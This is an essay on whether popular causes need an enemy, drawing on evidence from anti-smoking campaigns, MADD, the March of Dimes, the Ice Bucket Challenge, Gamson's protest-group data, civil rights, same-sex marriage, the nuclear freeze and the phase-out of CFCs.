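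A later anti-smoking campaign did well without making the tobacco industry its subject, which is the strongest reason to doubt that such campaigns need an enemy. In 2012 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US government's public-health agency, launched "Tips From Former Smokers". Its advertisements show what smoking has done to real people's health and tell viewers where to get help quitting.

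*Association Between the Tips From Former Smokers Campaign and Smoking Cessation* (Murphy-Hoefer, Davis and colleagues, 2020) compared places with more and less advertising, as the "truth" studies did, using 35,275 survey responses from 9,653 smokers. With no advertising, 32.5% of smokers would have tried to quit in a given three months. The average amount of advertising, about 12 viewings per person, raised that by 3.9 percentage points. From 2012 to 2018, the campaign led to an estimated 16.4 million attempts to quit, about a million of which lasted at least a year.

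Only about 6 in 100 attempts to quit lasted, and the researchers had to take the rate of later relapse from other studies. Several of the researchers also worked for the CDC, so the agency was evaluating its own campaign. Even so, a million people is a lot. We can't tell from the two campaigns whether blame or testimony works better, because "truth" was meant to keep teenagers from starting to smoke and "Tips" was meant to get adults to quit.

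### Support for tobacco laws

Blaming tobacco companies could affect policy more than personal habits. A smoker can quit for health reasons without an opinion about Philip Morris, but a voter who thinks the company deceives people may want the government to restrain it.

For *Adolescent Support for Tobacco Control Policies and Associations with Tobacco Denormalization Beliefs*, Chen, Ho and colleagues (2019) asked 13,964 secondary-school students in Hong Kong about 14 possible policies, such as higher tobacco taxes. Among those who didn't smoke, students with a lower opinion of the tobacco industry were more likely to support each policy. The link was strongest for a ban on smoking scenes in films that under-18s can watch, where each extra point of distrust, on a scale from 0 to 6, went with 27% more support.

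Students who thought smoking was more harmful were also more likely to support all 14 policies. An American study that Chen and colleagues summarise found a similar pattern with advertising. More people supported indoor smoking bans in places with more anti-industry advertisements, and the same was true of advertisements about the harms of smoking. Neither kind was linked to support for bans on tobacco advertising, which is odd for the anti-industry advertisements because those bans target the industry most directly. On this evidence, a campaign can build support for tobacco laws by blaming companies, but probably also by talking about harm.

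Among students who smoked, opinions of the industry were associated with support for fewer of the policies, only two or three. That may be partly because the survey included only 718 smokers, and partly because smokers have the most to lose from higher taxes and smoking bans.

### The people who still smoked

Cigarette companies were the villain in these campaigns, but smokers became an outgroup too. The Norwegian study *Is the perceived public stigma of smokers associated with value opposites?* says that tobacco denormalisation as a whole has reduced smoking, but cites growing evidence, mostly from interviews and similar research, that the policy has stigmatised people who still smoke, including those who have tried and failed to quit.

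In Scotland, adult smoking fell from 28% in 2003 to 21% in 2016, but it remained concentrated in the poorest areas. *E‐cigarettes, vaping and performativity in the context of tobacco denormalisation* reports that people who were already marginalised bear most of the stigma of smoking, and that some smokers have come to look down on themselves.

In principle, blaming the industry should protect smokers from stigma, because it presents them as people whom a company deceived. Bans, taxes and graphic warnings seem more likely to cause it. A smoking ban, for example, sends smokers outside, where other people can see them.

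## Which causes became popular without an organised opponent?

Tobacco companies would have fought anti-smoking campaigners even if no commercial had mentioned the industry. Some causes never face such an opponent, so they are a good place to look for a popular idea without an outgroup.

The sociologists John McCarthy and Mark Wolfson set out the usual way of distinguishing such causes from others in *Consensus Movements, Conflict Movements, and the Cooptation of Civic and State Infrastructures* (1992). Consensus movements have wide support and lack organised opposition, while conflict movements have the support of a minority or a narrow majority and have to overcome organised opponents, as trade unions did. The distinction doesn't depend on hostility, so a consensus movement can still despise people who don't organise against it.

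McCarthy and Wolfson argue that some consensus movements grow so fast because they can use organisations that already exist. For example, ten volunteers who each knock on 50 doors a week would need 16 weeks to reach 8,000 households. If 40 parents' associations with 200 families each put the campaign's leaflet in their newsletters, it would reach the same number in one mailing. The associations will do this only if hardly any of their members object, which rules out most causes with organised opponents. State agencies can also help with grants and official endorsements, because few voters will complain. The campaign also has no opponents spending money to rebut it.

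### Mothers Against Drunk Driving

Much of the evidence for this account comes from the American campaign against drink-driving. Candy Lightner founded Mothers Against Drunk Driving (MADD) in California in August 1980, a few months after a drunk driver killed her 13-year-old daughter. The driver was on bail for another drink-driving offence, and a police officer told Lightner that he would probably never go to prison.

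Candy Lightner, the founder of Mothers Against Drunk Driving (MADD), began by asking the state for a task force on drink-driving. According to The Communication Initiative's *Social Construction of an Alcohol Problem*, which summarises a 1988 study by the sociologist Craig Reinarman, politicians could safely support this because nobody was likely to oppose it. Journalists took up the cause for much the same reason, and Lightner gave them emotional press conferences. MADD also won some grants and hired a direct-mail firm, which wrote to a list of Christian households.

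Low (2004), in *Collective Action and News Report Framing*, gives figures for MADD's growth from a directory of American associations:

| Year | Local chapters | Members |
|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 91 | 20,000 |
| 1985 | 251 | 26,000 |
| 1986 | 320 | 600,000 |
| 1990 | 400 | 1,000,000 |
| 1994 | 430 | 3,200,000 |

The number of chapters is probably a better measure of MADD's growth than the membership figures. Membership can hardly have grown 23-fold in a year in which MADD opened 69 chapters and hired 13 staff, so the directory probably changed what it counted as a member, perhaps by including people who had only sent money. *How Americans Learned to Condemn Drunk Driving*, by the historian Barron Lerner (2019), describes the 600,000 as volunteers, which may overstate their involvement.

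MADD did well on all four outcomes. Low found that two national newspapers and three television networks reported on drink-driving significantly more from 1981 to 1990 than before. According to Lerner, MADD ranked as America's favourite charity in several surveys, the public came to condemn drunk drivers as criminals, and states had passed more than 700 new drink-driving laws by the mid-1980s. In July 1984, Ronald Reagan signed the law that led every state to adopt a drinking age of 21.

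### The killer drunk

MADD did have a villain, though, in drunk drivers, who never formed an organisation to defend themselves. The group's original name was Mothers Against Drunk *Drivers*. Low quotes Reinarman's observation that its members were "repeatedly railing against the 'Killer Drunk'" and called drink-driving the only socially acceptable form of homicide. Supporters used this language while the movement was still growing, so drunk drivers meet the first section's test for an outgroup.

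MADD also couldn't draw on an existing hatred of drunk drivers. According to Low, Americans before 1980 tended to identify with drunk drivers because so many Americans drank and drove, and courts treated offenders as ordinary citizens who had slipped up once. MADD needed people to stop thinking "that could have been me". It may have helped that anyone could leave this outgroup by handing over the car keys, whereas people can't so easily leave a despised ethnic group or party. Low found that reporters came to portray drunk drivers as somewhat more deviant but only partly adopted MADD's vocabulary.

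MADD blamed individual drivers rather than the alcohol industry. Another campaigning group, the Center for Science in the Public Interest, was attacking the industry's advertising at the time. The Communication Initiative's summary gives MADD's focus on drivers as a reason why television networks could support it without risking their income from alcohol advertising. Alcohol producers also came to support Lightner's efforts, because her message drew attention away from their own part in the problem. MADD's relationship with the industry has lasted, and it lists a joint campaign with the brewer Anheuser-Busch and the taxi company Uber among its milestones.

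But MADD also wanted some laws that the drinks industry opposed. Lerner reports that the industry "vehemently opposed" a higher drinking age and a lower legal limit for alcohol in the blood, which could reduce its sales in a way that prison sentences for drunk drivers didn't. There was consensus on the aim of fewer deaths and on much of the punishment, but not on every law that MADD wanted.

MADD is therefore a less clear example of a cause that grew without an organised opponent. Its number of chapters more than tripled between 1984 and 1986, during and after the fight over the drinking age, so much of its growth came when it already had an organised opponent on at least one of its main demands. It is still a good example of a movement that grew without making its organised opponent the villain.

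### Dimes against polio

The American campaign against polio is a much clearer case. President Franklin D. Roosevelt, who was diagnosed with the disease in 1921, founded the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis in January 1938. The comedian Eddie Cantor asked radio listeners to post ten-cent coins to the White House and called the appeal the March of Dimes. People sent 2,680,000 dimes, worth $268,000.

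The foundation then opened chapters across the country and raised money through many existing institutions. Cinemas passed round collection boxes, and schools gave children cards with slots for coins. One evening in January 1950, mothers in Phoenix, Arizona, called at every house with its porch light on and collected about $45,000. Other cities copied them.

The money paid for patients' care and for research, including Jonas Salk's work on a vaccine. About 1.8 million schoolchildren took part in its 1954 trial, in which some received the vaccine and others served as a comparison group. After researchers announced in April 1955 that the vaccine worked, Congress voted $30 million to help states vaccinate people. Reported cases in the United States fell from about 58,000 in 1952, the worst year, to fewer than 6,000 in 1957.

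The March of Dimes spread, won agreement, mobilised huge numbers of people and was followed by a change in policy. It fought a virus, and its posters showed children on crutches rather than anyone to blame for their illness. Republicans who disliked Roosevelt were not treated as an outgroup, since the foundation wanted their donations too. During the 1916 epidemic, many New Yorkers had blamed Italian immigrants for spreading polio, but the March of Dimes became a national habit without reviving that accusation.

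Polio is the kind of counterexample sought in the first section. It also counts against Gamson's view that a disease without a "they" behind it is too vague a target for action, because the threat was vivid to parents, who kept their children away from swimming pools every summer. A threat may need to be vivid to mobilise people, but it can be vivid without a human culprit.

The March of Dimes had advantages that few causes share. The president founded it, it asked most people for very little, and no industry stood to lose if polio disappeared.

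### The Ice Bucket Challenge

In the summer of 2014, millions of people filmed themselves tipping iced water over their heads. Each then nominated friends, who had 24 hours to do the same or give money to research on amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a fatal disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. Many did both.

The rules explain most of the spread. Suppose everyone nominates three friends and half of them accept. Each round is then 1.5 times as big as the last, so 100 participants lead to about 5,800 in the tenth round after them and about 330,000 in the twentieth. The same arithmetic explains the collapse, because once most of a person's friends have already taken part, fewer than one nominee in three accepts and each round is smaller than the last. None of this depends on anger at anybody. Participants had an audience and a public invitation that was awkward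 to refuse.

More than 17 million people posted Ice Bucket Challenge videos on Facebook. The ALS Association, the American charity that benefited most, received $100.9 million between 29 July and 29 August 2014, compared with $2.8 million in the same weeks of 2013. The challenge raised about $115 million for the association in total, but a repeat in August 2015 raised roughly 1% of that. Sander van der Linden used the challenge as his main example in *The nature of viral altruism and how to make it stick* (2017). He argued that social pressure can make people act quickly, but that they stop when the pressure does unless they have come to care about the cause themselves.

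Annual donations to the association nevertheless settled about 25% above their level before the challenge, and it spent most of the windfall on research. In December 2021, Congress passed a law to fund ALS research and access to experimental treatments, but this came seven years after the challenge, so it is hard to say how much the challenge contributed.

The Ice Bucket Challenge spread very widely and briefly mobilised people to give a lot of money. It hardly needed to win agreement, because people already thought ALS was bad. The nearest thing to an opponent was probably the Catholic Archdiocese of Cincinnati, which told its schools not to send money to the ALS Association because the association had funded research using embryonic stem cells. Very few participants can have had the archdiocese in mind. The challenge is good evidence that something can go viral without an enemy, but weaker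 evidence that an idea can, because many participants may have remembered the ice better than the disease.

### Is support that costs nothing worth having?

A critic could accept all three cases and still say they don't matter. Michael Schwartz and Shuva Paul argue that consensus movements cannot bring about social change. Their chapter, *Resource Mobilization Versus the Mobilization of People*, appeared in 1992 in the same book as McCarthy and Wolfson's. In their view, people readily agree with a movement that asks nothing of them, but their support is shallow and won't survive a fight. As soon as the movement demands something that would take money or status from a powerful group, that group organises against it and the casual supporters leave.

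The help that lets these movements grow quickly can also limit what they ask for. A charity that relies on a brewer's donations will hesitate to ask for a tax on beer, and a group that meets in a church hall has a reason not to upset the congregation. Leaders may drop awkward demands without anybody telling them to. A conflict movement has to recruit people willing to put up with hostility, so it has fewer supporters, but a larger share of them will stay when the other side fights back.

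John Lofland had made a related criticism in *Consensus Movements* (1989), a study of Americans in the 1980s who paired their towns with towns in the Soviet Union. Many of them were worried about nuclear war and might have opposed their government's weapons policy. Instead they organised friendly visits and exchanges, which offended almost nobody and did nothing to remove the weapons. Lofland called this "derailed dissent". While Schwartz and Paul worry that easy support can't win anything difficult, Lofland worries that it may occupy people who would otherwise have attempted something difficult.

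The first criticism fits the Ice Bucket Challenge, since most of the participation vanished within months. It is harder to apply to the March of Dimes, because people kept giving for 17 years before there was a vaccine. However, Schwartz and Paul could answer that a vaccine isn't *social* change, since nobody had to give up power or profit to get it. MADD is the best test, because it wanted to change both the law and the drink-driving habits of millions of people.

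MADD probably had a few hundred groups of committed people and a very large number of donors who did little else. After 1987 the number of chapters barely grew, from 375 to 430 over seven years, while the directory's count of members rose from 600,000 to 3.2 million. Schwartz and Paul were probably right about the donors, but the committed people mattered out of proportion to their numbers. They lobbied legislators and sat in courtrooms to monitor how judges sentenced drunk drivers. *Understanding Activist Leadership Effort in the Movement Opposing Drinking and Driving* (Dorius and McCarthy, 2011) found that local leaders tended to put in more hours a week where their chapter did more to support victims, and that this predicted their hours better than their personal characteristics did. Helping bereaved families in court may hold a group together as well as opposing an enemy can.

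### What happened to drink-driving

Road deaths give the strongest evidence of change. *Epidemiology and Consequences of Drinking and Driving* reports that 26,172 Americans died in crashes involving alcohol in 1982 and 17,419 in 2002, a fall of 33%. Other traffic deaths rose by 43% over the same period, mainly because Americans drove 77% more miles. If deaths involving alcohol had also risen by 43%, there would have been about 37,400 in 2002, more than twice the actual number. Safer cars and better roads should have reduced both kinds of death, so they can't explain why one fell while the other rose.

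The American population was also getting older and more women were driving, which mattered because young men do most of the drink-driving. Dang (2008), in *Statistical Analysis of Alcohol-Related Driving Trends, 1982-2005*, tried to separate the effects of these and other changes for the US government's road safety agency. She used records of drivers in fatal crashes to estimate how a driver's chance of having a blood alcohol level of 0.08% or more depended on age and sex, the time and place of the crash, how much people were drinking, and which of five kinds of law the state had passed. She then predicted what would have happened if only some of these things had changed after 1981.

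| What the model allows to change | Predicted share of drivers at 0.08% or above, 1998 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 34.9% |
| Age and sex of drivers | 27.4% |
| Age, sex and alcohol consumption | 26.9% |
| Age, sex, alcohol consumption and state laws | 21.4% |

Changes in who was driving account for 7.5 of the 13.5 percentage points of the total fall, lower consumption for half a point, and the laws for 5.5, or about 41%. Voas and Fell (2011), in *Preventing Impaired Driving Opportunities and Problems*, cite Dang's analysis for a share of 44%. The split isn't exact, because several of these changes happened at once and the effect of one can be misattributed to another. But the laws clearly had a substantial effect, and they included the higher drinking age, which the drinks industry had opposed.

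How much of this was MADD's doing is harder to say. Dang considered including the activists' efforts in her model, but figures for the number of chapters in each state and year weren't readily available. She suggests that part of what the model credits to the laws comes from the enforcement and publicity that made them work. Voas and Fell link the activists to a fivefold increase in drink-driving bills in state legislatures. MADD also went on pressing state governments after the first wave of laws. In 1993 it graded each state's efforts from A to D, and Russell, Voas and colleagues (1995), in *MADD rates the states*, found that the grades helped to advance important state laws. (Voas and Fell have both written sympathetically about MADD, and *MADD rates the states* describes the group's own programme, so they may be inclined to give it the benefit of the doubt.)

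There are good reasons not to give MADD all the credit. Drink-driving deaths fell at around the same time in other industrialised countries, which Voas and Fell attribute partly to better breath tests. Death rates from all motor vehicle crashes in the United States had been falling since 1968, 12 years before Lightner founded her group, according to *Temporal trends in motor vehicle fatalities in the United States*. The Harvard School of Public Health also launched a national campaign for designated drivers in 1988. In the school's *Driving home the message* (2013), a retired Texas policeman remembered it as the answer to drivers who asked him how else they were supposed to get home.

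If states would have passed laws only half as effective without the activists, the movement accounts for under three of the 13.5 points, or about a fifth of the fall, plus whatever it achieved by making drink-driving shameful. A fifth is only an illustrative guess, but it would mean hundreds of lives saved a year, enough to contradict the claim that this kind of movement can't change anything.

Schwartz and Paul's claim is therefore too strong as it stands. A defender could argue, with some justification, that MADD became a conflict movement when the industry began to fight it, and that it won the higher drinking age as one. Even so, a movement can gather support while its aim is uncontroversial and keep enough of it when an opponent appears. The theory would lead us to expect MADD's supporters to leave in 1984, but they didn't all leave.

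A weaker version of the criticism holds up better. The share of drivers in fatal crashes with a blood alcohol level over 0.08% stopped falling after 1997, when most states had most of the laws, though Dang points out that the laws were still keeping the figure down. By then the public argument was fading too. Ross (1997), in *The rise and fall of drunk driving as a social problem*, treated the episode more as a change in how Americans interpreted crashes than as a change in the facts, and thought it might be ending. According to *Clinical Action against Drunk Driving*, the United States still has a remarkably high rate of drink-driving deaths compared with other countries, and politicians there rarely promise to act because opponents can easily portray them as prohibitionists.

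Some measures used in other countries, such as random breath tests for drivers, face constitutional obstacles in the US as well as public opposition. Higher taxes on alcohol don't raise the constitutional problem, but they would have cost every brewer and every drinker money, including the great majority of drinkers who never drove drunk. Dang found that changes in those taxes had been very small compared with the price of a drink.

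## How have causes with powerful opponents treated them, and what followed?

Campaigners who want something that would cost others money, such as a higher tax on alcohol, can rarely avoid an organised opponent. They can still choose whether to call the opponent a murderer or speak of it politely, whether to give evidence at hearings or block the road outside, and whether to hold out for everything they asked for or settle for half. These choices are separate, so strikers who shut down a factory can be civil to its owner and still refuse anything less than a 10% rise. But researchers often group hostile language, disruptive tactics and firm demands together as "militancy" or "extremism", and readers can easily mistake a finding about strikes for a finding about insults.

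### Groups that tried to remove their opponents

William Gamson's *The Strategy of Social Protest* (1975) was the first systematic comparison of groups that challenged powerful people or institutions. He took a random sample of 53 from the hundreds that had done so in the United States between 1800 and 1945, and recorded what each group wanted, how it behaved and what it got.

Gamson measured success in two ways. A group won *acceptance* if its antagonist came to treat it as a legitimate spokesman for the people it represented. It won *new advantages* if those people gained what the group had sought, during the challenge or in its aftermath. Giugni (1994), in *The outcomes of social movements*, names the four combinations: full response (both), co-optation (acceptance only), preemption (new advantages only) and collapse (neither). According to Fuller (2005), in *What Works*, 49% of the groups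 won new advantages, and 58% won at least one of the two kinds of success.

Gamson also recorded whether each group wanted to *displace* its antagonist, meaning to remove or destroy it rather than just change what it did. In Fuller's example from the early labour movement, organisations that sought concessions from employers had some success, but those that wanted workers to take over the companies did not.

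| Goal | Groups | Won acceptance | Won new advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displace the antagonist | 16 | 2 (12.5%) | 1 (6%) |
| Change what the antagonist does | 37 | 23 (62%) | 25 (68%) |

The gap is very large, but displacing an opponent is also much harder than winning a concession. An employer can grant a pay rise and stay in business, but an employer whose workers want to seize the company gains nothing by compromising. The table doesn't show that groups failed because they hated their opponents, since a group's goal is not a reliable sign of how it feels about them. For example, a union that loathes the owner may want only a shorter working day.

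Among groups that did not seek displacement, ambitious demands don't seem to have been a handicap. *A Little Opposition is a Good Thing and Other Lessons* (Porter Magee, 2019) reports that 68% of those with bolder goals won acceptance, against 56% of those with more limited goals. With only 37 groups across the two categories, that difference amounts to about two groups.

Gamson published his data with the book, so other sociologists could check his results with better statistical methods. *The success of protest groups* (Steedly and Foley, 1979) found that groups that threatened to replace or destroy established ones usually failed, and that groups with many strong allies did better than groups that fought alone. Specific and limited goals also helped in their analysis, which is another reason not to rely on the 68% figure. In 1992, Frey and colleagues tried three versions of the sample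 and again found that groups did worse if they split into factions or tried to displace established groups.

Jack Goldstone, Gamson's sharpest critic, reanalysed the data in 1980 and concluded that a group's organisation and tactics made no difference, and that broad national crises mattered far more. Other critics objected that trade unions made up a large part of the sample, and that the 53 cases weren't independent because one group's victory could help another. Gamson's finding about displacement has held up better than his findings about tactics.

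Those results about tactics also group personal abuse with disruption. Gamson used "constraints" to mean actions that put an antagonist at a disadvantage, including strikes, boycotts, violence and attempts to humiliate individual enemies through personal abuse. *The Outcomes of Social Movements*, a textbook chapter with the same title as Giugni's review, reports that groups that used constraints succeeded more often than average, and that nonviolent constraints were more strongly linked with success than violent ones. These results don't show whether the abuse added anything to what the strikes would have achieved alone.

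Even the link between violence and success is hard to interpret. Gamson thought groups tended to use violence when they were already confident of winning, so it may have been a sign of strength rather than a cause of success. Studies of strikes also disagree. *Was It Worth the Effort* (Giugni, 1998) reports that violent strikes in Italy between 1878 and 1903 were less successful than peaceful ones, while researchers found the opposite in France.

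All of Gamson's groups had an antagonist, because he chose them for challenging one. But *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), by Frank Baumgartner and four other political scientists, compares proposals with and without opponents. It draws on more than 300 interviews with lobbyists about a random sample of issues in Washington, and finds that a proposal was more likely to fail if nobody mobilised against it. For example, few politicians in the 1990s disputed that the US Postal Service needed reform, and there was little organised opposition, but Congress kept failing to act. Baumgartner and his colleagues argue that every proposal has to compete for attention, and that conflict attracts it.

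Porter Magee, who runs an education campaign group, takes this as a reason to welcome opponents and draw them into the debate. But the opposition may be a result of a proposal's good prospects rather than their cause, since lobbyists have little reason to spend money fighting a proposal that is unlikely to pass. In any case, opponents can draw attention to a proposal by arguing against it, even if its supporters are not hostile in return.

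### Civil rights and the police in Birmingham

Opponents of the American civil rights movement bombed churches and beat demonstrators. The movement disrupted whole cities and made demands that would end a social order, but Martin Luther King tried to keep hatred out of it. In *Stride Toward Freedom* (1958) he wrote, "We are out to defeat injustice and not white persons who may be unjust." The organisers of the 1963 Birmingham campaign planned to fill the city's jails, but they had volunteers sign a pledge to refrain from violence "of fist, tongue, or heart".

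In his speech at the March on Washington, King condemned Alabama's "vicious racists" and its governor's defiant language. But he condemned them for what they did and left them room to stop. In Gamson's terms, the movement mostly wanted to change what white officials and businesses did, though Black voters later removed some of the officials from office.

In Birmingham, for example, campaigners planned to combine demonstrations with a boycott of shops, and to provoke enough arrests to overwhelm the jails. According to Fuller, the campaign was short of volunteers until other leaders began to include children while King was out of town. Some people had feared that the campaign would anger Bull Connor, the city's commissioner of public safety, but King expected that a violent response would outrage the public and force the federal government to step in. In May, Connor's men turned dogs and fire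 hoses on the young marchers in front of photographers, so the campaigners had little need to call the officials cruel themselves.

Even nonviolent disruption was unpopular at the time, but people can dislike a protest and still come to support what it asks for. In 1961, the Freedom Riders rode buses into the South to challenge segregation, and Gallup found that 61% of Americans who had heard of them disapproved of them. In August 1963, 60% of those who had heard of the planned March on Washington viewed it unfavourably. Yet by October 1964, three months after Congress passed the Civil Rights Act, 58% approved of the law.

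In *Agenda Seeding* (2020), Omar Wasow measured the effects of Black-led protests from 1960 to 1972. Nonviolent protests led newspapers and members of Congress to talk more about civil rights, particularly when the police or white vigilantes attacked the protesters. In counties near such protests, the Democratic share of the presidential vote rose by 1.6 to 2.5 percentage points. When protesters started the violence, coverage and public concern moved towards crime and disorder.

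It is hard to show that protests caused these changes, because places with more protests may have differed politically anyway. Wasow addressed this problem for 1968 by using rainfall. Riots broke out in many cities after James Earl Ray murdered King that April, but heavy rain tends to keep people indoors. If April rainfall affected November votes only by reducing riots, the difference in votes between wet and dry counties can be used to estimate the riots' effect. Wasow estimated that violent protests moved white voters towards the Republicans by 1.5 to 7.9 points, probably enough to give Richard Nixon the presidency, since he won the popular vote by less than one point.

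That "only" is a strong assumption, because Jonathan Mellon has catalogued 194 variables that researchers have linked to the weather, and rain might have affected votes through any of them. Other riots also seem to have had different effects. *Can Violent Protest Change Local Policy Support?* (Enos, Kaufman and Sands, 2019) found that both Black and white voters in Los Angeles became more supportive of spending on public schools after the 1992 riot. Studies of how governments responded to riots in the 1960s are inconsistent too. Giugni cites one that found more spending on controlling rioters and another that found more redistribution to the poor.

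Wasow distinguishes violent protests from nonviolent ones, though both can be disruptive, as riots and sit-ins are. He didn't measure how protesters spoke about white people, so his results support the movement's refusal to use physical violence much more directly than its rule about speech.

### Same-sex marriage and the people who voted against it

Campaigners for same-sex marriage in the United States also faced organised opponents, including large churches and the National Organization for Marriage. The opponents won ballot after ballot, including one in California in November 2008, when 52% of voters approved Proposition 8, which banned same-sex marriage.

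Campaigners then studied why they kept losing. They found that many heterosexual voters thought people like themselves married for love and commitment, but that gay couples wanted marriage for the rights and benefits. The campaign had encouraged this belief by talking about hospital visits, inheritance and discrimination. Freedom to Marry, the national group founded by Evan Wolfson, switched to stories about couples who had spent decades together, often with parents or grandparents explaining how they had changed their minds. These relatives gave undecided viewers a way to switch sides without admitting they had been bigots.

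In November 2012 the campaign won all four statewide votes on the subject, after losing in more than 30 states. Gallup's figures for national support are consistent with a successful change of message, but they leave room for other explanations:

| Year | Support for legal same-sex marriage |
|---|---|
| 1996 | 27% |
| 2004 | 42% |
| 2009 | 40% |
| 2011 | 53% |
| 2015 | 60% |
| 2025 | 68% |

Support for same-sex marriage grew by an average of one point a year up to 2009 and by more than three points a year from then until 2015, when the Supreme Court legalised it nationwide. The first 13 points came while campaigners were still talking mainly about rights. Over the whole period, more people came out to their families, and younger, more tolerant voters replaced older ones. President Obama endorsed same-sex marriage in May 2012. Some supporters had also ignored the gentle approach, boycotting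 businesses whose owners had donated to the Proposition 8 campaign and posing for photographs with "NOH8" painted on their faces. We can't know how the campaign would have gone without them.

There is better evidence about deep canvassing, a method that volunteers at the Los Angeles LGBT Center developed after the defeat. They went to neighbourhoods that had voted for Proposition 8 and held long conversations on doorsteps. The canvasser asks for the voter's view, listens without judging, and invites the voter to describe a time when others judged them. The canvasser then tells a story of their own.

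The first famous test of these conversations appeared in the journal *Science* in 2014, when Michael LaCour and Donald Green reported that a single talk with a gay canvasser had lastingly increased support for same-sex marriage. *Science* retracted the article in 2015, after David Broockman, Joshua Kalla and Peter Aronow found irregularities in the data and LaCour failed to produce the original responses.

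Broockman and Kalla then ran a genuine test, on prejudice against transgender people. For *Durably reducing transphobia* (2016), 56 canvassers talked to voters in Miami for about ten minutes each, either about transgender people or, for comparison, about recycling. Across the two groups, 501 voters came to the door, though some didn't complete the follow-up surveys. The voters who had talked about transgender people were less prejudiced, and the difference lasted at least three months. They were also more supportive of a law against discrimination, even after the researchers showed them the opponents' arguments.

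In *Reducing Exclusionary Attitudes through Interpersonal Conversation* (2020), Kalla and Broockman compared conversations about unauthorised immigrants that contained only arguments with conversations that also included an exchange of stories without judgement. Arguments alone had no effect, but the conversations with stories reduced hostile attitudes by 0.08 standard deviations for at least four months.

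The effect is small for the amount of volunteers' time it takes, though it lasts much longer than the effects of most attempts at persuasion. Campaigners can learn from it how to treat a voter who disagrees with them, rather than how to treat the opposing organisation. A canvasser could listen patiently to a churchgoer and then denounce the church's lobbyists, but these experiments didn't test whether the churchgoer would open the door again.

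### The nuclear freeze

In 1980 Randall Forsberg, an American arms researcher, wrote a short proposal that the United States and the Soviet Union should both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Because both governments would have to do the same thing, people could support the proposal without deciding which superpower was the villain. Its supporters described the arms race itself as the danger, so their enemy was impersonal.

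In little more than two years, the proposal spread widely, won broad agreement and mobilised its supporters. In some polls, more than 70% of Americans supported a freeze. On 12 June 1982, up to a million people gathered in New York's Central Park for one of the largest demonstrations in American history. That autumn, voters approved freeze measures in nine of the ten states that voted on them, with about 60% of the overall vote in favour.

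President Reagan opposed the nuclear freeze movement because he wanted to build up American forces first and negotiate afterwards. He suggested that people who wanted to weaken America were manipulating many sincere supporters of the freeze. He also borrowed some of the movement's language. In a radio address in April 1982, he said that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", and told people who protested against nuclear war that he was with them.

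Policy changed much less than opinion. In May 1983 the House of Representatives passed a nonbinding freeze resolution by 278 votes to 149, but within weeks it voted to fund the MX, a new nuclear missile. The Senate rejected the freeze that autumn. Reagan carried 49 states in 1984. By then, *The Outcomes of Social Movements* notes, the public had turned from nuclear weapons to the economy. Support for the freeze had also been weaker than the headline figures suggested. It dropped sharply when pollsters asked people to suppose that the Soviet Union would cheat or end up ahead.

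The European peace movement campaigned against particular American missiles and the governments that had agreed to host them. It used blockades and peace camps, and it brought hundreds of thousands of people on to the streets of Bonn, London and other cities. The missiles still began to arrive in late 1983. This weakens an argument that supporters of the enemy thesis could make, that the freeze failed because it had nobody to hate.

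The freeze may have had slower effects. Fuller cites the political scientist David Meyer, who argues that it forced Reagan to soften his rhetoric and strengthened supporters of arms control in Congress, which eventually led to the first agreement to reduce nuclear arms. That treaty, signed in December 1987, also depended on Mikhail Gorbachev, who took power in Moscow in 1985 and was willing to make concessions his predecessors had refused. It's hard to say how much Reagan would have changed his position without the marches.

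### DuPont and the ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. Shoppers could act on this threat by themselves, which they couldn't do with nuclear weapons. Many Americans switched to roll-on deodorants and pump sprays. Johnson Wax announced in 1975 that it would stop using CFCs in its aerosols, and the federal government banned most CFC sprays in 1978.

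The companies that made CFCs fought further rules. DuPont, the largest producer, stressed how uncertain the science was, and in 1980 manufacturers and users of CFCs formed the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy to lobby against regulation. Environmentalists lobbied for it, and the Natural Resources Defense Council sued the government to make it act, a firm demand that didn't require the public to hate anyone.

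DuPont had also made a promise that its critics could hold it to. In the mid-1970s it said it would stop making CFCs if credible evidence showed that they threatened health. In 1985 British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica was falling drastically each spring. The following year DuPont and the Alliance dropped their opposition to international limits, and in September 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which committed them to halving the use of the main CFCs by the end of the century.

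Early in 1988 three US senators wrote to DuPont asking it to keep its promise. The company refused on 4 March. Eleven days later an international panel of scientists reported that ozone was falling over much of the northern hemisphere as well, and on 24 March DuPont announced that it would phase out CFCs. Governments later tightened the treaty to ban CFCs completely in rich countries from 1996. A UN-backed scientific panel estimated in 2023 that the ozone layer would recover to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica.

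Business interests greatly helped the effort to regulate CFCs. James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe (1997) argue in *There's money in the air* that DuPont backed international regulation partly because it expected to profit. The company was well placed to develop substitutes, but these cost more than CFCs and would sell widely only if governments restricted CFCs. A global rule would also bind its foreign competitors. Because CFCs were a small part of its business, DuPont could give them up, which is not a realistic option for a company whose main product is the problem, as cigarettes are for Philip Morris.

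The ozone campaign suggests a practical reason to leave an opponent room to change sides. When DuPont changed its position, the treaty gained a supporter that knew how to make CFC substitutes. If campaigners had demanded the company's destruction, it would have had less reason to cooperate. But DuPont changed its position only after the evidence had strengthened, regulation had become more likely and the prospect of new sales had improved, so the campaigners' politeness can't explain much of the change.

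### Attention and sympathy

Disruptive protests get into the news more easily than polite ones, but they can make people like the protesters less. Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff (2020) call this *The Activist's Dilemma*. In six experiments, participants read about either moderate protests or extreme ones, such as blocking a highway or vandalising property. The movements included campaigns for animal rights, against abortion and against Donald Trump. Extreme protests reduced support for the movement in every experiment, and support for its central cause in five of the six. Participants thought the extreme actions immoral and felt they had less in common with the protesters. This happened largely regardless of participants' prior views on the issue.

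Participants in an experiment have to read about the protest, but outside the laboratory people may never hear of a moderate march, in which case it loses no sympathy. Whether disruption gains more attention than it loses sympathy probably depends on how well known the cause already is. In Apollo Surveys' *Social Change and Protests* (2023), 69% of 120 academic experts thought disruptive tactics were effective for issues that already have high public awareness and support. This is expert opinion, not a measurement. The experts also ranked the strategic use of *nonviolent* disruption as the most important tactical factor.

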